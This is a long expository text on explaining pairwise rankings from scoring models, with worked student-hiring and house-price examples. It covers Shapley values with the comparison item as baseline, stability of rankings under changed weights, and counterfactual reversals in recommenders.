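| Subject | Weight | x | y | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anatomy | 8 | 74 | 74 | 0 |
| Biology | 7 | 89 | 71 | +126 |
| Chemistry | 7 | 74 | 84 | −70 |
| Diagnosis | 6 | 81 | 91 | −60 |
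| Epidemiology | 6 | 68 | 77 | −54 |
| Forensic pathology | 5 | 84 | 76 | +40 |
| Genetics | 6 | 79 | 73 | +36 |
| Total | | | | +18 |

Candidates x and y each lead in three subjects, and x's leads total 202 points while y's total 184. It is hard to see from the grades alone why x ranks higher. Ouerdane's method breaks the comparison into smaller ones. x's lead in biology (126) outweighs its deficits in diagnosis and epidemiology (114), and its leads in forensic pathology and genetics (76) outweigh its deficit in chemistry (70). Since these comparisons cover every deficit and use each subject only once, x must rank above y.

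The reader can follow this explanation without knowing the weights and can question each step separately. A doctor might agree that biology makes up for epidemiology but deny that it also makes up for diagnosis. She could then identify the exact trade-off she rejects, which a list of pros and cons would not let her do.

Finding such pairings is easy if each deficit has its own larger advantage. If one advantage can cover several deficits, or several advantages can combine, the problem becomes NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. Standard optimisation software still found the shortest explanations in fractions of a second in tests on invented data with up to 40 criteria. Some comparisons have no explanation of this form. With both kinds of grouping allowed, explanations existed for more than 90% of the invented comparisons and over 99% of those from a logistic regression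 on breast tumour samples.

For the fifth and sixth students, final school marks outweigh work experience, and tenth-grade marks outweigh degree marks. This holds for both the illustrative contributions and those calculated from the list, so the pairings are more robust here than the smallest sufficient set. The pairings also never omit a reason favoring the lower-ranked candidate.

But the explanation presents each advantage of the lower-ranked candidate only as outweighed by a larger advantage of the other, so it reads as an argument for the ranking. This suits an auditor who wants to check the model's reasoning. A manager who hasn't decided yet may do better with two plain lists of the candidates' advantages, so that she can weigh them herself.

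### Neutral wording

Castelnovo and colleagues use a program to write the text under strict rules. The text should mention only differences, in short, simple sentences, and include the reasons for both items. It should contain no numbers or percentages, no judgemental words such as "right" or "good", and no qualifying words such as "solid" or "interesting". It should also avoid suggesting that the algorithm approves of a candidate, since this could encourage over-reliance.

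In their example, the manager reads that candidate 00079 ranks higher "according to the current algorithm reasoning" and that she can change the order. The text then lists two characteristics in favour of each candidate, in the same form and without praise or apology.

The example does not entirely follow its own rules. It opens by suggesting that "both individuals are qualified for the job", a judgement that an estimate of someone's chance of finding any job at all cannot support. A program that printed the same opening for every pair would also describe the two weakest applicants on the list as qualified.

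The text also gives the sixth candidate's reasons in the wrong order, mentioning degree marks before work experience although the chart shows that work experience contributed more. Without numbers, a reader is likely to take the first reason as the main one, so the program should list each candidate's reasons from the largest contribution to the smallest.

The phrase "in favour of" can also mislead when a high score is undesirable. In the credit card example, the characteristics "in favour of" a customer are those that make the customer more likely to leave, but an employee could easily read them as signs of loyalty. "Raises this customer's estimated risk of leaving" is longer but unambiguous.

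### Leaving out the numbers

School marks are useful in an explanation because most managers understand "90.9 against 65.5" at once. They learn much more from it than from "a higher score", which could equally describe the half-mark difference between the first and sixth students. The case for leaving out numbers comes from Miller's finding that people get little from probabilities and statistical relationships in an explanation, and a school mark is neither. That case is stronger for contributions in log-odds, since few managers could interpret "+1.30".

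More seriously, the template leaves out the size of the gap between two candidates. The third and fourth students, 00139 and 00097, had scores of 0.9959 and 0.99578. In log-odds, the gap between them is 0.03, less than a twentieth of the gap between the fifth and sixth. The third had better tenth-grade marks, and the fourth had better final school marks and degree marks. The template's text for this pair looks just like its text for the fifth and sixth. A manager with three interview places would learn which candidate ranked higher and why, but not that the model scored them almost equally.

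Castelnovo and colleagues say they chose the fifth and sixth students partly because the gap was larger, so their example does not show this problem. The chart beside the text does not solve it, because its bars are percentages of the gap. They show which reasons are larger than others, but not how large the gap is.

Such a small gap may come from the choice of training sample rather than a real difference between the students. The researchers trained the model on about 140 students, and a different 140 would have produced somewhat different weights. A shift of a few hundredths could reverse the order of the third and fourth students, while reversing the fifth and sixth would take a larger one. The employer could train the model several times on different samples and report how often each candidate ranks higher. If the order of two candidates keeps changing, the manager should treat them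 as tied and decide on other grounds.

A neutral text can still include the numbers a manager can use. For the fifth and sixth students, it might read as follows.

> Candidate 00079 ranks above candidate 00188. Higher final school marks (90.9 against 65.5) and tenth-grade marks (84 against 78.5) favour 00079. Work experience, which 00079 lacks, and higher degree marks (67 against 64.5) favour 00188. The difference in final school marks counted most, followed by work experience. The advantages of 00188 cancel more than half of the lead that 00079 gains from school marks. The model estimates that both candidates have about a 99% chance of finding a job.

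The last sentence breaks the rule against percentages, but it stops the manager from reading a difference of less than one percentage point as a clear win. Castelnovo and colleagues illustrated their method without testing it on users, so it is unknown whether managers decide better with this version than with the original.

### Features that overlap

Exact contributions can still be arbitrary when two features contain much the same information. Suppose every applicant takes two typing tests and gets almost the same result in both. A scored ten points more than B on each. A model could give the first test a weight of 0.1 and ignore the second, give each test 0.05, or give the first 0.2 and the second −0.1. All three versions score A 1.0 higher than B, and they would make nearly identical predictions for everyone else. But the explanation would attribute the gap to the first test alone in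 the first version and to both tests in the second. In the third, it would list A's better result on the second test as a factor in B's favor.

Castelnovo and colleagues removed highly correlated variables from the credit card data before training, mainly to protect the model's performance. The model still used both the number and the total value of a customer's transactions, which are probably correlated. The text for their example pair mentions the number but not the value, so a reader cannot tell whether both variables favored the same customer.

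Reporting the combined contribution of overlapping features is safer. In the typing example, the typing tests together contribute 1.0 in all three versions. Deleting one of the tests also gives a stable explanation, but the contribution reported for the remaining test then represents both.

### What the model never saw

The explanation can mention only features that are in the model. The researchers dropped every feature that was not statistically significant, including gender, MBA marks and employability test results. A manager hiring MBA graduates may be surprised that the explanation never mentions their MBA marks. The dropped features may still matter to her, since the significance test shows only that they added little to the model's estimate of who would find a job.

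A ranking can be correlated with a feature that is missing from its explanations. If men in the data had work experience more often than women, a positive weight on work experience would favour men on average without gender appearing in any explanation. To check for this, an auditor has to compare the ranks of men and women directly.

The weights are also limited in what they show about the world. *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation* (2024) reviewed business research and found that many studies had used explanations of a model as evidence about the direction and strength of real effects. But an explanation reflects only one of many accounts that fit the data. Explanations were more likely to match the truth when several models that predicted about equally well agreed on which features mattered. That study concerned estimated explanations of complex models, but exact explanations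 have the same limitation. The weight on work experience shows how this model ranks students, so it would be a mistake to promise a student that a summer job will improve her prospects by the same amount.

Other facts were never in the data, such as whether a candidate's work experience was in the right industry, or whether the job starts before the candidate can move. An explanation that names the features the model used helps a manager bring in such facts. A manager who sees "work experience: yes" can ask what the work was, and may find that 00188 spent a year doing the job she is trying to fill.

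## Dividing the score gap when the model is opaque

Many ranking systems have no readable weights. A neural network's score can't be written as a short sum of its features, and a supplier may keep even a simple model secret. But anyone who can submit records and see their scores can still divide the score gap between two items among their features, by submitting records that mix the two items' values. Most methods for doing this use the Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 as a way to share a group's winnings among its members.

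A score gap can be hard to divide between features because the effect of one feature can depend on the value of another. Suppose a model multiplies two features, so that score = x₁ × x₂. Item A has x₁ = 2 and x₂ = 3, so it scores 6. Item B has 1 for both and scores 1, which leaves a gap of 5. Raising x₁ from 1 to 2 adds one point if x₂ is 1, but three points if x₂ is 3. No single weight for x₁ fits both cases, so the additive formula for models with known weights does not apply.

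### Switching one feature at a time

One solution is to start with B's record and replace its values with A's, one feature at a time, noting how much the score changes at each step. Two features can be replaced in two orders.

| Order | Records scored | Effect of x₁ | Effect of x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ first | (1,1), (2,1), (2,3) | +1 | +4 |
| x₂ first | (1,1), (1,3), (2,3) | +3 | +2 |
| Average | | 2 | 3 |

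A feature's Shapley value is its average effect over all possible orders, here 2 for x₁ and 3 for x₂. These values add up to the gap of 5 because every order starts at B's score and ends at A's. The starting record, here B's, is called the baseline.

We can reach the same result another way. Changing only x₁ adds one point, and changing only x₂ adds two. The other two points appear only when both features change, and the Shapley value splits them equally. So "x₂ contributed 3 of the 5 points" is correct, but one of those three points depends on x₁ being higher as well.

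For n features, the contribution of feature i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of features that leaves out feature i, and |S| is the number of features in S. v(S) is the score of a mixed record with A's values for the features in S and B's values for the rest, so the second bracket is the effect of then switching feature i from B's value to A's. The first bracket is the share of all feature orders in which exactly the features in S come before i.

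Shapley proved that only this division meets four conditions: the shares add up to the total, members who always make the same difference get the same share, a member who never makes a difference gets nothing, and when two games are combined, each member's share is the sum of their shares in the separate games. Splitting the two shared points equally is a convention rather than a finding about the model, because these conditions are sensible for people dividing money, and fairness doesn't apply to features.

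### Why the baseline should be the comparison item

Most software explains one item at a time, against a baseline such as a record of zeros or the average of many records. Subtracting one item's explanation from another's can divide the score gap differently than comparing the two items directly. With (0,0) as the baseline, A's score of 6 divides into 3 and 3, and B's score of 1 into 0.5 and 0.5. Subtracting gives 2.5 for each feature, where the direct comparison gave 2 and 3. Both answers add up to 5, so checking the sum cannot show which is right.

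A different pair does show it. Item D has x₁ = 2 and x₂ = 1 and scores 2. A has the same x₁ and scores four points more. With D as the baseline, x₁ contributes 0 and x₂ contributes 4. Subtracting D's single-item explanation from A's instead gives 2 for each feature, so half of A's lead appears to come from a feature on which they are equal. This breaks Lipton's rule that an explanation should cite a difference. The comparison item is therefore the right baseline for explaining why one item ranks above another. In an additive model, the choice of baseline makes no difference, because switching a feature's value changes the score by the same amount whatever the other features' values are.

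The direct method has a drawback when someone reads several explanations in a row. Item C has the values 0 and 0 and a score of 0.

| Comparison | x₁ | x₂ | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| B over C | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Sum of these two | 2.5 | 3.5 | 6 |
| A over C, directly | 3 | 3 | 6 |

Although the score gaps add up along the list, the explanations for them do not. Someone who combined the first two explanations would conclude that x₂ mattered more than x₁ in putting A above C, but comparing A and C directly gives x₁ and x₂ equal importance.

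Contributions found by subtraction from a common baseline add up along the list, but unless the model is additive, no method can both do this and always give zero to a feature whose value two items share. If the contributions add up, each item must have a fixed amount for each feature. If shared values also always give zero, that amount can depend only on the feature's value, so the score is a plain sum of these amounts. A manager who wants to know why the third applicant ranks above the seventh should therefore ask for that comparison directly rather than combine the comparisons in between.

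### A real item as the baseline

Estate agents already value a home this way, by finding a similar one that sold recently and adjusting its price for the differences. Xu, Chau and Burden (2025), in *From Abstract to Actionable*, applied Shapley values to such comparisons and called the results Pairwise Shapley Values. They used a model that predicts sale prices in King County, Washington. For one home, the explanation was that having 430 square feet less than a comparable home lowered the predicted price by $27,000, while traffic noise two levels lower raised it by $38,000.

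Two common single-item methods put the contribution of the same home's floor area, 1,360 square feet, at −$97,000 and −$316,000. Both methods hide a feature by averaging over many substitute values. The first draws the substitutes from the whole dataset, and the second draws only values that are plausible given the home's other features. A reader of either result cannot tell what floor area the home is being compared with.

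Xu and colleagues also converted the results into dollars per square foot. Seven single-item methods gave averages from about $95 to $260. Direct comparisons gave averages of $189 to $191, whether the researchers picked the comparison homes at random, by general similarity or by estate agents' criteria. They report no significant difference between the three, although their p-values range from 0.0002 to 0.018. The close averages suggest that the choice of comparison home hardly affects the overall picture of the model, though it can still change the explanation of a particular home a good deal.

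In another test, they changed only the floor area of 500 homes, by up to 250 square feet. The direct comparison assigned the whole change in price to floor area, while the method that draws plausible values spread it over several features. The direct comparison could not have failed this test, since by definition it assigns zero to any feature that doesn't change, so the test is better evidence of the other method's weakness. The researchers call their explanations more intuitive, but they measured properties of the numbers, not what readers understood.

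### Too many records, and impossible ones

An exact calculation needs the score of every mixture of the two items. Four features give 16 mixtures, but 30 features give more than a billion. Features on which the items agree can be left out, so two applicants who share 20 of their 30 values need only 1,024 mixtures. Xu and colleagues point out this shortcut but had not yet built it into their software, which estimates each feature's share of the gap from a sample of mixtures. The software took 0.08 seconds per home, compared with 1.7 to 2.7 seconds for the methods that average over many records. Using a baseline of zeros was just as fast, so the speed comes from substituting one value instead of many.

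Some mixtures describe people who could not exist. Suppose applicant A is 48 and has 25 years' experience, and applicant B is 23 and has one year. One mixture is a 23-year-old with 25 years' experience. The training data contains nobody like that, so the model's score for this record may be almost arbitrary, yet it affects the contributions of both age and experience. The explanation would then be faithful to the model but depend partly on how it scores impossible applicants.

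Xu and colleagues reduce the problem by choosing a comparison home similar to the one being valued. This works for houses because any comparable sale will do, but a manager who asks about the sixth applicant needs a comparison with that applicant, however different from the fifth. In her case, it is safer to switch linked features together, so that age and experience, for example, share one contribution.

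Another remedy is to fill in only plausible values, as the second single-item method does in the home example. This makes the mixtures realistic, but a feature that the model ignores can then receive a contribution because it is correlated with one that the model uses. An auditor checking whether a model used applicants' postcodes could therefore get a false alarm. *Explaining Preferences with Shapley Values* (Hu, Chau and colleagues, 2022) reports that researchers disagree about which way of filling in values is correct, and that some hold it depends on the purpose. For the auditor's question, the method that leaves out correlations is better, because it gives zero to any feature that never changes the model's output.

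### Models that compare items two at a time

The models so far score each item separately. Some models instead compare two items and predict which will win. Their predictions can form a cycle, in which Anna beats Ben, Ben beats Chloe and Chloe beats Anna. No set of individual scores can reproduce a cycle, so there are no single-item explanations to subtract.

Hu and colleagues developed Pref-SHAP for these models. It hides or reveals a feature in both items at once, fills the hidden values with plausible ones from the data, and measures how the predicted preference changes. Each feature therefore gets a single contribution, whereas the simpler approach of joining the two records and explaining them as one would give it two, one per item. Those two contributions could differ just because of which item came first.

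The Pref-SHAP paper reports a test on 40,000 invented contests between 1,000 items in three groups. Each pair of groups had a different deciding feature, so no group was best overall. In contests between two of the groups, Pref-SHAP identified the deciding feature, but explanations based on a single score per item did not. They failed partly because the model they explained could not fit these contests with a single score per item. That model scored 0.71 at predicting winners, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, while the pairwise model scored 0.98.

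The gains on real data were smaller. On 60,000 battles between Pokémon characters, the pairwise model scored 0.86 and the single-score model 0.82. Pref-SHAP identified both speed and type as important, while the single-score explanations identified only type. On professional tennis matches, the pairwise model scored just 0.58. Hu and colleagues nonetheless used it to explain Novak Djokovic's defeats, and found him weaker against shorter opponents, on clay and indoors. These factors may explain the model's predictions, but it predicts tennis too poorly to be good evidence of Djokovic's actual weaknesses.

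If the preferences do come from a single score, Hu and colleagues consider subtraction correct, and their definition, Pref-SHAP, reduces to it. Pref-SHAP can therefore credit a feature on which the two items are equal, as in the comparison of A and D. It is most useful for preferences that no single score can describe.

### Does an explanation need the whole list?

ter Hoeve, Schuth and colleagues (2018), in *Faithfully Explaining Rankings in a News Recommender System*, argue that nobody can explain an item's rank without looking at every item in the list. In their example, three features have weights of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. The top article has the highest possible value, 1, on each and scores 1. The feature with the weight of 0.5 contributes most to that score. But its lowest possible value is 0.6, which would still leave the article with 0.8 and in first place. The feature with the weight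 of 0.3 can fall to 0, which would cut the score to 0.7 and drop the article to second. So the feature that contributes most to the score is not the one that could cost the article its place.

This is a good argument against explaining an item in isolation. Ter Hoeve and colleagues add that comparing pairs falls short for similar reasons, but their example doesn't show this. The top article loses its place when its score falls below the runner-up's, which is between 0.7 and 0.8. Anyone who compared just those two articles would reach the same conclusion without looking at the third article in the list.

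When a system scores each item separately, the order of two items can be explained from those two alone. Standke and colleagues (2026) rely on this in *The Importance of Parameters in Ranking Functions* when they calculate how likely one item is to rank above another, ignoring all other items. Explaining why an item ranks fifth, however, requires considering the whole list.

The explanation also depends on whether the system scores items jointly. For example, a news service may rank an article lower because a higher one covers the same story, so removing the higher article would change the order of the others. One can test for this by submitting the two items without the rest of the list. If their scores change, the other items are part of the explanation.

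ter Hoeve and colleagues also argue that a system trained to get whole lists right needs an explanation of whole lists. Heuss, de Rijke and Anand (2024), in *RankingSHAP*, note that such a system usually still learns to give each document its own score and then sorts by score. If so, comparing two documents is enough to explain their order, however the developers trained the system.

LISTEN, a method built by ter Hoeve and colleagues, changes one feature of one article at a time and measures how much the order of the list changes. This took about 30 seconds per article, too slow for a service that needs millions of explanations, so the researchers trained a neural network to imitate LISTEN. The network took about a millisecond and was 98.7% accurate in tests. It adds another possible source of error, though, because it can fail to reproduce LISTEN's result even when that result is correct.

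In a two-week trial, readers who received the network's reasons behaved much like readers who received the service's old rule-of-thumb reasons. This satisfied the company, which wanted faithful explanations that did not change what people read. But readers in both groups looked at only about one reason for every 28 articles they read, so the trial had little chance of finding an effect.

### Choosing what to divide

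Shapley values can divide any number that depends on the features. For a ranking, that number might be an item's score, its rank, or whether it makes the shortlist, and the same feature can matter a great deal for one and not at all for another. If the top five applicants get interviews, a feature that lifts one applicant from 40th to 10th greatly improves her rank but doesn't get her an interview, while a feature that lifts another from sixth to fifth gets him an interview by changing his rank by one place.

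In *ShaRP*, Pliatsika, Fonseca and colleagues (2025) provide software that calculates contributions to all of these and to the outcome of comparing two items. They conclude from quantitative tests and a usability study that explanations of rank complement explanations of score and help people interpret rankings. For the manager's question about the fifth and sixth applicants, the gap between their scores is the natural number to divide. Contributions to making the shortlist may be more useful to an applicant who asks what kept her off it.

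Other methods divide a number that describes the whole list. RankingSHAP, by Heuss and colleagues, hides a feature in every item at once and measures how much the order changes, usually with Kendall's tau. Tau is the number of pairs of items in the same order in both rankings minus the number in the opposite order, divided by the total number of pairs. It is 1 if the two orders are identical and −1 if one reverses the other.

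Heuss and colleagues illustrate its use with two hiring models. One uses an applicant's university to adjust for different grading schemes, and the other favours one university and discriminates against another. A list of the most important features would probably include the university and the minimum job requirements for both models. The sizes of the contributions would help distinguish the models, because the biased one relies more on the university than on whether the applicant meets the requirements. This is useful to someone choosing between models, but it would not explain to a particular applicant why she came sixth.

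In *RankSHAP*, Chowdhury, Zick and Allan (2024) assign each word a share of NDCG, a standard measure of search quality that gives more credit for relevant documents near the top of the ranking. They tested how well the seven words with the largest shares could reproduce a search engine's ranking. On average, RankSHAP did 26% better than the best earlier method. For a search model built on the language model BERT, the rank correlation (tau) between the reproduced and original orders was 0.59 for ten documents and 0.39 for 100.

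These figures mean that even the best of these explanations put only about 80% of the pairs in the right order for ten documents, and about 70% for 100. It may be a fair summary of how the search engine ranks documents overall, but it can't safely be used to explain why the fifth document ranks above the sixth.

Chowdhury and colleagues also showed 30 people sets of five short passages with a chart of contributions and asked them to guess the order. People who saw RankSHAP's contributions reached an average tau of 0.56, compared with 0.52 for RankingSHAP and 0.23 for random contributions. Chowdhury and colleagues report a 19% lead over the strongest competitor, but 0.56 is about 8% higher than 0.52.

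### Explaining the weights instead of the items

Many rankings, such as university league tables, use weights that somebody chose, and a reader may want to know how much those choices matter. Standke and colleagues apply the Shapley value to the weights themselves. In their example, four items have two features each, and each feature's weight could be 1 or 2. The actual weights are both 1. The table gives the scores under all four combinations of weights (the letters are added here).

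| Item | Features | Weights 1, 1 | Weights 1, 2 | Weights 2, 1 | Weights 2, 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 20, 26 | 46 | 72 | 66 | 92 |
| Q | 30, 13 | 43 | 56 | 73 | 86 |
| R | 40, 0 | 40 | 40 | 80 | 80 |
| T | 0, 39 | 39 | 78 | 39 | 78 |

Doubling either weight alone reverses the order of three pairs, and doubling both changes nothing, so the two choices matter equally for the order as a whole. They matter unequally for T, because doubling the second weight would move it from last place to first, while doubling the first would leave it last. Compared with picking the weights at random, setting the first to 1 raises T by three-eighths of a place on average, and setting the second to 1 lowers it by nine-eighths.

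So the same calculation on the same table supports both "the two weights matter equally", which is about the list, and "the second weight matters three times as much as the first", which is about T. If an explanation only identifies which weight was "important", the reader can't tell whether it was important for the list or for T.

Standke and colleagues show that many questions of this kind take too long to answer exactly when there are many features, but that random sampling gives a good estimate for all of them. The order of two items is one of the easier cases. Here, P beats T under three of the four combinations. An employer who chose the weights by judgement could report a figure like this beside each close decision to show how far the order depends on that judgement.

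### When two methods disagree

Large disagreements like the one over the home's floor area are common. Chowdhury and colleagues report that two earlier methods for explaining rankings give contradictory explanations when their settings change. They also cite a study of search models in which changing the baseline produced nearly unrelated explanations for the same query. Heuss and colleagues trace such disagreements to different unstated meanings of "important". On that view, both figures for the floor area could be correct answers to different questions, but a home buyer who saw only one couldn't tell.

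Shapley proved that only one division meets his conditions, but somebody must first fix the baseline, the way of filling in hidden values and the number to divide, so the proof does not resolve the disagreement. Even the scale of the score matters. If the model in the first example reported the logarithm of x₁ × x₂, every item with positive values would keep its place in the ranking. But the logarithm of a product is a sum, so the effects of the two features would no longer depend on each other, and the reasons would add up along the list.

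Random error can also make methods disagree, but it is easier to deal with. Software that samples mixtures can give different contributions each time it runs, and the differences shrink as the sample grows. If two methods still disagree with large samples, they are computing different quantities, and the person preparing the explanation should match the calculation to the reader's question. For "why is A above B?", that means using B as the baseline, dividing the score gap, and stating both choices beside the result.

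When several choices remain reasonable, such as which linked features to switch together, the explanation should include only what holds under all of them. If work experience favoured the sixth applicant under every choice, but by different amounts, the explanation can name work experience without ranking it. If it favoured different applicants under different choices, the explanation should describe the effect of work experience as unclear.

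### A check before showing the explanation

Contributions that add up to the gap can still mislead, particularly if the reader sees only the largest few. *Valid Explanations for Learning to Rank Models* (Singh, Wang and colleagues, 2020) tests an explanation by rerunning the ranking, first with only the features named in the explanation and then with only the others. A good explanation should reproduce the original order in the first run but not in the second.

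For one search query, Singh and colleagues found that the five features with the largest Shapley contributions to the top document's score reproduced the order of the list with a tau of only 0.27, while five features chosen to explain the whole list reproduced it perfectly. Adding up the contributions for the top five documents did not reliably help. The researchers also point out that there is no principled way to combine single-item contributions into an explanation of a list.

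The same test works for two items and needs only two more runs of the model. The first run uses B's record with A's values for all the features that the explanation names, including those that count in B's favour. The score should move most of the way to A's. The second run uses B's record with A's values for all the other features, and the score should hardly move.

Suppose we explained A's lead over B in the first example by naming only x₂, the feature with the larger contribution. Giving B A's value of x₂ raises B's score from 1 to 3, which closes two points of the five-point gap. Giving B only A's value of x₁ raises its score to 2, which closes one point. The other two points come from the combination of the features, so the explanation fails the test. An accurate explanation is that A is higher on both features and that each adds more because the other is also high.

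If an explanation fails, the software can name more features and run the test again, up to a limit the designer sets in advance. With a complicated model, even a long list may fail. The software should then tell the manager that no short explanation accounts for the gap, rather than show her the two largest contributions as if they explained it.

Two further checks take almost no effort. Any feature that has the same value for both items should have a contribution of zero, and swapping A and B should reverse the sign of every contribution without changing its size. Exact Shapley values always pass both checks when B is the baseline for A and A is the baseline for B. A failure therefore points to a sample that is too small, a programming error, or software that uses a different baseline from the one stated.

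None of these checks can detect unrealistic mixtures, because the checks use mixtures themselves. They also can't detect a model deliberately built to give innocent-looking scores to mixed records. To find unrealistic mixtures, a person who knows the field can read a few dozen of the mixed records. If many are impossible, such as a 23-year-old with 25 years' experience, she should group the linked features and run the calculation again.

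## Finding what would reverse the order

An explanation of a score gap does not show how easily the order could be reversed. A manager may understand why candidate 00079 ranks above 00188 and still wonder what would have put 00188 ahead. To answer this counterfactual question, she could change the candidates' features, the weights the model gives those features, or, in a personal recommendation, the data about the user.

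Each kind of change that would reverse the order is useful to a different reader. A change to an applicant's features shows the applicant how far behind they were. A change to the weights shows an employer or auditor how much the order depends on someone's view of what matters. A change to the user data shows the person who receives a recommendation which of their past choices produced it.

### Changing an item

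When the weights are known, dividing the lead by a mark's weight gives how much that mark would have to change to reverse the order. In the illustrative figures, a difference of 25.4 points in final school marks contributes 1.30 to 00079's lead, so each point adds about 0.051. The whole lead is 0.80, equivalent to 15.6 points, so the order reverses if 00079's final school mark falls from 90.9 to below about 75.3. The table gives the same calculation for each mark, with everything else unchanged.

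| Feature | 00079 falls behind with less than | 00188 moves ahead with more than |
|---|---|---|
| Final school marks | 75.3 (now 90.9) | 81.1 (now 65.5) |
| Tenth-grade marks | 76.7 (now 84) | 85.8 (now 78.5) |
| Degree marks | 54.5 (now 64.5) | 77 (now 67) |

No change to work experience would help 00188, who already has it. If 00079 gained some, the lead would only grow.

Final school marks contributed most to the lead, but tenth-grade marks would have to change least to reverse the order, because each tenth-grade point counts about twice as much. Searching for the smallest change therefore gives a different feature from searching for the largest contribution. Which change is smallest also depends on the units. A fall of 7 points in one examination may be rarer than a fall of 15 in another, so it is fairer to measure each change against how much students' marks usually vary in that examination.

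These figures are useful for catching mistakes, but not as advice, because candidate 00188 cannot resit school examinations. If somebody typed 65.5 for a final school mark that was really 85.5, the error lost 00188 the interview. If the true mark was 70, the error did not change the outcome.

With more features, a search for the smallest change can produce a reason that is false when the two items are compared. *Counterfactual Explainable Recommendation* (2021) looks for the smallest change to a product's features that would remove it from the recommended list. Yu shows how this can go wrong with an example about headphones. A user gives battery life a weight of 4, comfort 5 and price 3. Headphone A rates 4.5, 3 and 3 on them, for a weighted total of 42, and headphone B totals 40. The smallest change that takes A below 40 is to cut its comfort rating from 3 to 2.5, so the method gives comfort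 as the reason for recommending A. But B is more comfortable than A, which the method doesn't detect because it uses only B's total and not its rating on each feature.

Yu instead swaps the two products' ratings on one or more features at a time until the order reverses. Here price is the only feature that reverses the order when swapped alone, so price is the reason that A ranks above B. For the students, swapping their tenth-grade marks would reverse the order, but lowering 00079's mark to match 00188's would not. A swap takes an advantage from one candidate and gives it to the other, so it changes the gap by twice the feature's contribution. In an additive model, any feature that contributes more than half the gap can therefore reverse the order by itself.

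In a test on reviews of electronics, removing the features that Yu's method identified changed the recommendation 73% of the time, against 51% for the older method. But the identified features did not clearly match users' own reviews any better. About 9% of them matched, against 8% for the older method, and they covered 16% of the features reviewers mentioned, against 17%. Yu's method seems to explain the recommender better, but not what users care about.

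A similar check can test a language model's claims. When a model says a rejected option lacked some fact, *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?* (2026) adds that fact and asks the model to choose again.

### What happens to everyone else

Castelnovo and colleagues point out that changing one item can alter the ranks of others. Suppose 00079's final school mark were 70. On the illustrative figures, the candidate's log-odds would fall from 5.14 to 4.07, below those of 00188 (4.35) and 00140 (4.10), who is now seventh, so 00079 would drop to seventh. If instead 00188 had 00079's mark of 90.9, 00188 would rise to third, and the candidates now third and fourth would each move down one place although nothing about them had changed.

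Who gets an interview can also depend on which of the two items changes. Raising 00140's score enough to pass 00079 would also move that candidate past 00188, into fifth place and an interview. Lowering 00079's score enough to reverse the pair would leave 00188 in fifth place and 00140 in sixth, without an interview. A rejected applicant should therefore hear about changes to their own record and the rank those changes would have given them.

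Even that answer holds only for this list. Next year's applicants will be different, and the employer may have retrained the model, so an applicant who reaches the mark that would have been enough this year may still miss the cutoff.

### Changing the weights

The value at which the score gap falls to zero and the order reverses is easy to find for any one weight. In the illustrative figures, 00188 moves ahead if the weight on work experience rises by about 89%, which takes its contribution from 0.90 to above 1.70. Reversing the order through one of the other weights would mean cutting the weight on final school marks by more than 60% or making the weight on degree marks five times as large. The weight on tenth-grade marks would have to become negative, because 00079 would still lead by 0.20 with those marks left out.

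A manager can use this without knowing what log-odds are. She only has to decide whether work experience should count nearly twice as much as it does in the model. If she thinks it should, she has a reason to interview 00188.

The order is less secure with the contributions calculated from the published list. To reverse it, work experience would have to grow from about 1.7 to 2.5, an increase of less than half. A final school mark just below 81 would also put 00079 behind. The reasons on both sides are larger with these contributions, so a smaller proportional change in one of them can close the gap.

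This matters most when people choose the weights by judgement. *The General Stability of Ranking* (Chen and Jagadish, 2026) gives the example of a hiring committee that scores candidates on aptitude and experience. Candidate A scores 97 and 95, and candidate B scores 99 and 89. With equal weights, A leads by 96 to 94. With 80% of the weight on aptitude, B leads by 97 to 96.6. The order changes when the weight on aptitude rises above 75%, so a committee that settled on 70% after some debate should know that a slightly higher weight would have put B first.

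Chen and Jagadish warn that if small changes in the weights produce a very different ranking, readers may suspect the organisation picked its weights to get the result it wanted. They also caution that a stable ranking is not necessarily a good one. A university ranking that gave nearly all its weight to library size might stay the same after any small adjustment and still be a poor guide to teaching.

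One simple test changes each weight in turn. *CAPE* (2026), which describes a system for ranking software vulnerabilities by urgency, multiplies each weight by 0.5 and by 1.5, adjusts the other weights to compensate, and ranks the vulnerabilities again. Across 30 cases, most of these changes had little effect. But halving either of two weights lowered the rank correlation below 0.90, the paper's threshold for stability, in more than a third of the cases. The developers can use this result to decide which weights to set most carefully.

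For the two students, we can apply the same multipliers to one weight at a time. No single change reverses the order when we use the illustrative contributions. With the contributions calculated from the list, halving the weight on final school marks reverses it, and so does raising the weight on work experience by half.

A stability score for the whole list is less helpful to these two candidates. *A Nutritional Label for Rankings* (2018) proposes publishing one with every ranking, based for example on how steeply the scores fall from one rank to the next. But a list can be stable overall and fragile at the cutoff. Chen and Jagadish ranked 500 universities with equal weights, then tried about a million small variations of those weights. Only 7% of the variations kept exactly the same top 100, yet on average more than 98 of the original 100 stayed in. That is reassuring for a student who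 wants a list of good universities, but less so for the university in 100th place, because the few that drop out are presumably near the bottom of the hundred.

### Changing the user's data

A personalized recommender may rank the same films or products differently depending on the user's history. *From Intrinsic to Counterfactual* (2021) looked for a small change to a user's features that would reverse the order of two recommendations. Such a change can affect both items. *Plausible Counterfactual Explanations of Recommendations* (2025) notes that a change that lowers one item's score may also lower all the others and leave the order unchanged. A method that explains why one item ranks above another therefore has to track both scores.

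Varasteh and colleagues look for items in the user's profile, such as films the user has liked, whose removal would put the lower recommendation above the higher one. Their most successful version trains a neural network to produce a mask, which gives each film in the profile a number between 0 and 1.

1. The network estimates how much each film in the profile supports the higher recommendation, and then how much it supports the lower one.
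2. The program multiplies the first number by one minus the second. A film that supports the two recommendations at 0.9 and 0.8 gets only 0.18, while one that supports them at 0.6 and 0.1 gets 0.54.
3. During training, the program runs the unchanged recommender on masked profiles. It adjusts the network so that the films with high mask values widen the gap between the two recommendations, and their removal lowers the score of the higher one. It also penalises large masks.
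4. To explain a pair, the program removes films from the highest mask value downwards, a tenth of the profile at a time, and reruns the recommender until the order reverses.

Two measures describe how well this works. The smallest reversing removal is the number of profile items removed by the time the order first reverses. Coverage is the share of users for whom the order reverses at some point in the sequence of removals.

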